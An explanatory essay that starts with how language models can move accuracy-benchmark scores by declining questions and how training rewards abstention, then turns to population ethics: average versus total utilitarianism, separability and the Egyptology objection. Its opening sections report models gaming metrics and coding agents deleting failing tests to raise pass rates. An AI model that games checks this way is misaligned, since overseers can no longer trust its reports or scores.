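Benchmarks for factual accuracy have begun to distinguish declining to answer from answering wrongly, but models can still change the denominator of some of their scores. SimpleQA reports an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions. It equals twice the number of right answers, divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. If a model has probability q of answering a question correctly, attempting it adds 2q to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the expected score whenever q is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 60 per cent should therefore answer when it is more than 30 per cent sure, but at an F-score of 20 per cent the threshold drops to 10 per cent, so weaker models have more reason to guess.

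AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, uses a fixed penalty for its main index. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point and declining leaves the index unchanged. On this scale, o4-mini's SimpleQA results would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini's −4, so both would have scored higher by declining every question. The benchmark also publishes a hallucination rate, which divides wrong answers by all responses that weren't right and is easier to manipulate. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong and 10 declined has a rate of 30/40, or 75 per cent. If it declines 20 of the questions it would have got right, the rate falls to 30/60, or 50 per cent, although the model makes just as many mistakes and is less useful. Publishing the index beside the rate exposes this, because the index falls from 30 to 10.

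A model can also change the denominator if it can edit the list of items it will be scored on. Coding agents, for example, have raised the share of tests they pass by deleting tests that fail.

### What has worked in training

A penalty for errors works well with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the mean for a group of answers to the same question. Suppose a right answer gets 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. If the model is right three times out of four and declines once, the mean is 0.75, so declining scores 0.75 below it. If the model is wrong three times and declines once, the mean is −0.75, so declining scores 0.75 above it. Training therefore discourages declining on questions the model can usually answer and encourages it on the others. With rewards of only 1 and 0, declining would get the same reward as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) trained models with three such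 rewards and reported fewer hallucinations across four benchmarks than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The method needs a model that already declines sometimes, because training can't reinforce declining in a group where the model never does it.

The most dependable result about length is that dividing by a constant keeps wrong answers from growing longer. Claims about accuracy are harder to compare because researchers used different models, stopped training at different points and often relied on small tests. Mu and colleagues evaluated one unchanged model four times on AIME 2024. Its scores differed by up to 6.7 points when they averaged four attempts at each problem, and by up to 1.4 points when they averaged 32. Liu, Yin and colleagues tracked AIME 2024 scores averaged over 32 attempts, so LUSPO's gain of 2.9 points is probably more than chance variation in testing. Chance variation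 in training could still explain some of the gain, since a second run of the same method may produce a somewhat different model.

For the missing comparison, researchers would train the same models with each divisor (the answer's own length, the group's total, a constant and the balanced rule) and repeat every run several times. They would include one model whose answers vary little in length and one whose answers vary a lot, and change the standard deviation separately. They would report the lengths of right and wrong answers, and use a length penalty to bring the methods to the same average number of tokens before comparing accuracy. If LUSPO still led GSPO at equal length, the corrected gradient would explain the lead. If it didn't, developers could get the same benefit by letting the model write more.

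Abstention needs a similar test. Researchers could train three copies of one model, one on accuracy over attempted questions, one on accuracy over all questions, and one with a stated penalty for wrong answers, and then compare their accuracy at the same levels of coverage. A copy that had only learned to answer fewer questions would be no more accurate than the others when it had to answer as many as they did. The test should also include thresholds not used in training, because a model can learn to decline a fixed share of questions without learning which ones it is likely to get wrong.

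## Whether the value of one more person should depend on everyone else

When a language model is scored on accuracy over attempted questions, whether it should attempt one more depends on how reliable its other answers are. Average welfare makes the value of a life depend on other lives in the same way. A newcomer with a welfare of 6 lowers the average of the four people at 9, 8, 7 and 4. But suppose another 100 people live at 3 on a distant island, and neither group affects the other. The overall average is then about 3.2, and the same newcomer raises it. A total utilitarian counts the newcomer as a gain of 6 in both cases.

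Philosophers call a ranking separable if it never depends on people whom the choice leaves unaffected. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write X + Z for a population X together with a population Z that will exist whatever anyone chooses. A ranking is separable if, for any X, Y and Z,

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

Total utilitarianism and theories with a fixed critical level pass this test, but few others do. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) explains that separability, together with four other plausible assumptions, leaves only views that give each life a value of its own and add the values up. The other assumptions are that it doesn't matter who has which welfare level, that any two populations can be compared, that benefiting someone at nobody's expense is an improvement, and that small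 changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in value. Together, the five assumptions rule out average utilitarianism but allow prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

### The ancient Egyptians

Jeff McMahan objected to this dependence in 1981, and Parfit gave the objection its usual form in 1984. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Suppose past lives seem to average 48 and a couple's child would have a welfare of 50, so the child would raise the average. Archaeologists then discover that a tenth of all past people had a welfare of 78. This raises the estimated average to 51, so by this standard having the child would make the world worse, although nothing has changed for the child, the parents or anyone else alive. Philosophers call this the Egyptology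 objection.

An average utilitarian can accept the dependence and deny that it is absurd, as Grill does for future people. If someone sets up a trust fund for a descendant who will be born in 2207, and the population that year turns out to be twice as large as expected, he finds it plausible that the benefit is worth half as much. He thinks what matters about future generations is how well they do collectively. But he doesn't find this plausible for people who already exist, whose welfare seems to matter regardless of how many others there are.

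Another reply is to average only over people whom present choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the whole world better, and that people who follow the rule can work against each other. In their example, one planner creates either one person at 0, who will die before the next decision, or one person at −1, who will live alongside the next generation. Another planner then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

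If the first planner chooses the person at 0, the second planner ignores that person and creates the one at 6, because an average of 6 beats an average of 5. If the first planner chooses the person at −1 instead, the second creates the three at 5, because an average of 3.5 beats 2.5. The first planner counts everyone, and so foresees an average of 3 with the person at 0 and 3.5 with the person at −1. The first planner therefore creates the person at −1. Both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome. They needlessly create a miserable person even though they share a theory and all the relevant information.

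### Adding up an average for each year of birth

Grill's own answer is to keep the past in the calculation but make it cancel. For each year t, he averages the lifetime welfare of the people born in that year to get aₜ, and the value of a population is

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

The averages for past years are the same whatever anyone does now, so they don't affect any comparison. Humanity's survival also counts as good, because each further year with a positive average adds to the sum.

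Grill averages over whole lives and assigns each life to its year of birth, which avoids the objection about killing that moment-by-moment averages face. He uses an example to show what goes wrong if a life instead counts in every year the person is alive. One person lives for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 90. Another either lives for 80 years with a lifetime welfare of 50 or dies at 70 with 48.

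| | Average, years 1–70 | Average, years 71–80 | Sum over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person dies at 80 | 70 | 70 | 5,600 |
| Second person dies at 70 | 69 | 90 | 5,730 |

The early death raises the sum because it removes a below-average life from ten of the yearly averages. An optimizer can't change anyone's year of birth by killing them, so counting each person only in that year prevents this. If both people were born in the same year, the early death lowers that year's average from 70 to 69.

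An optimizer can still change the denominator by timing births. If 100 people with welfare 100 are born in the first year, none in the second and another 100 in the third, the yearly averages sum to 200. Delaying one birth by a few moments, from the end of the first year to the start of the second, raises the sum to 300. Grill's remedy is a moving average that includes births up to 15 years before and after each year.

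Tarsney and colleagues found a more damaging case, in which the same three people exist in both outcomes and all three are worse off in the second.

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 21 and 31 (average 26) | 11 | 37 |
| Second outcome | 30 | 20 and 10 (average 15) | 45 |

In the second outcome, everyone loses 1 and the person at 21 is born later. Moving that person between periods raises both averages, which is the Will Rogers phenomenon again. Neither an average nor a total utilitarian would prefer the second outcome, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

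The sum of averages does not remove the dependence behind the Egyptology objection either. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still need to know how happy the Egyptians were that year, even with no way to reach them. Tarsney and colleagues add that if other animals count, couples might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when swarms of cicadas hatch, because a happy child would make less difference to that year's average.

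Grill limits the view to future lives with positive welfare, and says that we must value people alive now and future lives of suffering in some other way. He also accepts that 5 billion years at a welfare of 1 would be as good as 5 million years at 1,000.

### When most people are unaffected

Keeping everyone in the average has a surprising consequence. Suppose N unaffected people have an average welfare of b, and an option adds n people with an average of w. The overall average changes by

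(Nb + nw)/(N + n) − b = n(w − b)/(N + n).

When N is much larger than n, N + n is almost the same for every option, so the change is about n(w − b)/N. Dividing by the same N doesn't affect the order of the options, so the average ranks them by n(w − b), which is their score under a critical-level theory with critical level b.

Tarsney and Thomas prove how large N has to be. Let S(X) be that critical-level score for population X, and |X| the number of people in it. If S(X) is greater than S(Y), the average also ranks X above Y whenever

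N > (|X| S(Y) − |Y| S(X)) / (S(X) − S(Y)).

The theorem requires the number of people to be finite and the unaffected people's average to be exactly b. The threshold number of unaffected people is generally higher when the options' scores are closer together.

Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other leaves them at 1 and creates 100 billion more people at 1.5. Everyone unaffected by the choice has an average welfare of zero.

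| Unaffected people | Average after raising ten billion to 2 | Average after adding 100 billion at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | **2.00** | 1.45 |
| 1 billion | **1.82** | 1.44 |
| 5 billion | 1.33 | **1.39** |
| 100 billion | 0.18 | **0.76** |

The order reverses at about 4.3 billion unaffected people, and above that number the average and the total give the same order. Around 100 billion humans have lived so far. Tarsney and Thomas also count animals, and estimate conservatively that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Weighting mammals by brain cells and lifespan, with mice as the typical case, makes a mouse count for less than a person but still leaves the equivalent of about 10¹³ people, a thousand times the number alive today.

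The past population may be too small for the approximation to hold in choices about the distant future, which by one estimate could contain 10⁵² lives. It would then hold only if even larger populations exist beyond our reach, such as alien civilisations, which is speculative. Even if it fails, average utilitarians would still have to care a great deal about human survival. If future people vastly outnumber everyone else, their existence raises the overall average by nearly w − b. By comparison, giving one extra unit of welfare to each of ten billion people today raises it by less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ if the average includes past mammals.

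The result also weakens one of the main reasons for preferring averages. Most animals are small and die young, so Tarsney and Thomas think b could be close to zero or slightly negative. If b is zero and more than about 110 trillion creatures are unaffected, an average utilitarian must prefer adding eleven trillion people at 0.1 to adding ten billion at 100, just as a total utilitarian does. A narrower form of the Egyptology objection still applies. The average utilitarian can ignore most facts about unaffected creatures but needs to know b, which may depend mostly on how prehistoric fish and mice fared.

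### Uncertainty about the size of the world

All of this assumes that the average utilitarian knows roughly how many other people there are. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney (2021) shows what can happen when she doesn't. He imagines Ava, an average utilitarian who gives a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the hypothesis that only she exists and has imagined everyone else. Ava can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others.

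If other people are real and 10¹⁸ creatures ever live, the gift raises the average by 10⁶/10¹⁸, or 10⁻¹², while keeping the single unit raises it by only 10⁻¹⁸. If solipsism is true, the gift helps nobody, and keeping the unit raises the average by 1 because the denominator is 1. Ava gives solipsism a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, so keeping the unit has an expected gain of about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times that of the gift. To maximize the expected average, Ava should therefore be selfish, although she is almost certain that generosity would do a million times more good.

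Ignoring very small probabilities would solve Ava's problem, but the same problem can arise with likelier hypotheses. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that only 10²⁰ creatures will ever live and a 99 per cent chance that at least 10⁵⁰ will. Helping one creature by a given amount changes the average at least 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller world, so an average utilitarian should decide almost entirely by what would be best in the smaller world. For the same reason, an average utilitarian who is unsure whether insects can suffer should mostly act as if they can't.

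This also limits how far average utilitarianism agrees with critical-level views. An average utilitarian who is nearly sure that the unaffected population is enormous may still have to choose as if it were small.

Another response is to change the theory of risk. Tarsney discusses a proposal from Teruji Thomas to divide expected total welfare by expected population. But suppose a fair coin determines the outcome of two plans. The first plan produces one person at welfare 10 if the coin lands heads and nine people at 20 if it lands tails. The second produces nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second plan has the higher average either way, yet Thomas's rule ranks the first plan higher, scoring it 95/5, or 19, against 60/5, or 12, for the second.

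*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a forum post, applies self-indication, the principle that one's own existence is evidence for a world in proportion to the number of people in it. If Ava's one-in-a-billion probability of solipsism is her estimate before she applies this principle, applying it lowers that probability to about 10⁻²⁷, because the ordinary world contains 10¹⁸ creatures. The gift is then a million times better than keeping the unit.

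Self-indication multiplies each possible world's probability by its population, which cancels the average utilitarian's division by population. When a choice doesn't affect how many people exist, the average utilitarian therefore weighs possible worlds as a total utilitarian would. This reply works, but self-indication also makes people nearly certain that the universe is crowded before they have looked at any evidence, and many philosophers reject it for that reason.

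### What people prefer when asked

Most of these arguments rely on intuitions, so it matters whether people other than philosophers share them. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. People favoured populations with higher total and higher average happiness, so neither the total view nor the average view alone describes their judgements. They also considered a population good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones.

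Participants even judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average, the conclusion Parfit thought nobody could accept. This judgement is non-separable, since adding the same people to an empty world would presumably look bad. Participants preferred the better total more strongly when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect. This is some evidence that careful thought favours totals, but a few minutes of reflection in an experiment won't expose anyone to every form of the repugnant conclusion.

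Participants also thought that creating happy people is good and creating unhappy people is bad, rather than neutral. In an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, nearly three-quarters of respondents likewise said that a child's future happiness and suffering would both be relevant to a couple's decision to have it. In *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, Aaron (2022) argues that confounding factors make that survey unreliable. For instance, someone may call a child's happiness a reason to have the child while thinking of how happy the parents would be.

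### A theorem about incompatible conditions

Even perfectly stable intuitions might not fit together. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, turns the argument from mere addition into a proof that no ranking of populations can meet all of these conditions:

1. If everyone becomes better off, and the only other change is to add people with lives worth living, the result is at least as good.
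2. If the same people exist in two outcomes, the one with higher average welfare and more equality is better.
3. Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living.
4. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third.

The conflict shows up in a population of ten people, each with a welfare of 100. By the first condition, raising them to 101 and adding a million people at 0.1 is at least as good. The average is now about 0.101, so by the second condition it is better to give all 1,000,010 people a welfare of 0.2 instead. By the fourth, a million people with lives barely worth living are then better than ten with excellent ones. The same steps work from any starting population, however large, so the third condition fails.

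Total utilitarians reject the third condition, while average utilitarians and defenders of a positive critical level reject the first. Few people reject the second. Greaves describes a theory, geometrism, that violates it by giving the most weight to whoever is best off. If Jim has 100 and Bob has 20, geometrism implies that moving both to 60 makes things worse, and that moving both to 65 can too.

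The theorem therefore shows that every theory violates at least one attractive condition, so proving that a theory violates one doesn't refute the theory. The theorem doesn't show that all violations are equally bad, or which condition to give up. Separability is not among its conditions, so it can't settle that dispute either.

Thomas (2016), in *Topics in population ethics*, argues that some impossibility theorems have little more force than the puzzle of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If it is vague which lives are good enough to count, an argument with many small steps may fail even though no single step is clearly false. The proof above has only two steps, so vagueness is a weaker objection to it.

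In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley applied theorems of this kind to the objectives designers give machines. He argued that a system with one precise objective would violate some strong moral intuition in high-stakes decisions. He recommended building in uncertainty, for example with a ranking that leaves some options unranked. As with a range of critical levels, the designer would need a rule for choosing among the unranked options.

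### What could change someone's mind

Thinking about copies might lead a believer in separability to doubt it. Suppose trillions of perfect replicas of an ancient Egyptian society had already existed. Forethought suggests that creating something new would then be more valuable than creating one more replica. Anyone who agrees thinks that unaffected people can matter to the value of adding others, at least when they are very similar to the people being added.

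A simplified version of Forethought's view gives each kind of life a value of x/(x + 1), where x is the total welfare of lives of that kind. The first life at a welfare of 1 adds 1/2, an exact copy adds only 1/6, and a life of a completely different kind adds 1/2. Ancient Egyptians would affect the value of adding a modern child only if their lives were much like the child's. The value of a new life depends on other lives far less than it would under an average, so someone can reject separability without accepting averages.

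The same example can support the opposite conclusion when the lives are bad. If Forethought's formula also covers suffering, 99 units of one kind of agony count as −0.99, and 198 units as about −0.995. Doubling the agony therefore lowers the total value by only about 0.005, which a single new kind of life at a welfare of 0.01 would outweigh. Forethought considers such cases the strongest argument against the view. If someone is sure that a victim's pain is just as bad no matter how many others have suffered it, they have a good reason to keep separability, at least for suffering.

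Risk creates a difficulty for separability itself. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* compares two gambles on the same coin toss. If the coin lands heads, gamble H pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, with overall probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If it lands tails, H pays nothing. Gamble T pays the same amounts on tails and nothing on heads, so the two are equally good. Now suppose the same coin toss has already determined, in the same way as H, the welfare of some Egyptians whom the choice doesn't affect.

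Choosing H then gives the whole world an even chance of nothing, and otherwise 4, 8, 16 and so on. Choosing T replaces the nothing with 2 and leaves the rest the same, so T is plainly better, although the choice doesn't affect the Egyptians' welfare. Wilkinson credits the argument to Jeffrey Russell and thinks a more careful principle can survive it. A person could also keep separability for certain outcomes and give it up for gambles, but then the Egyptians would still matter to some decisions.
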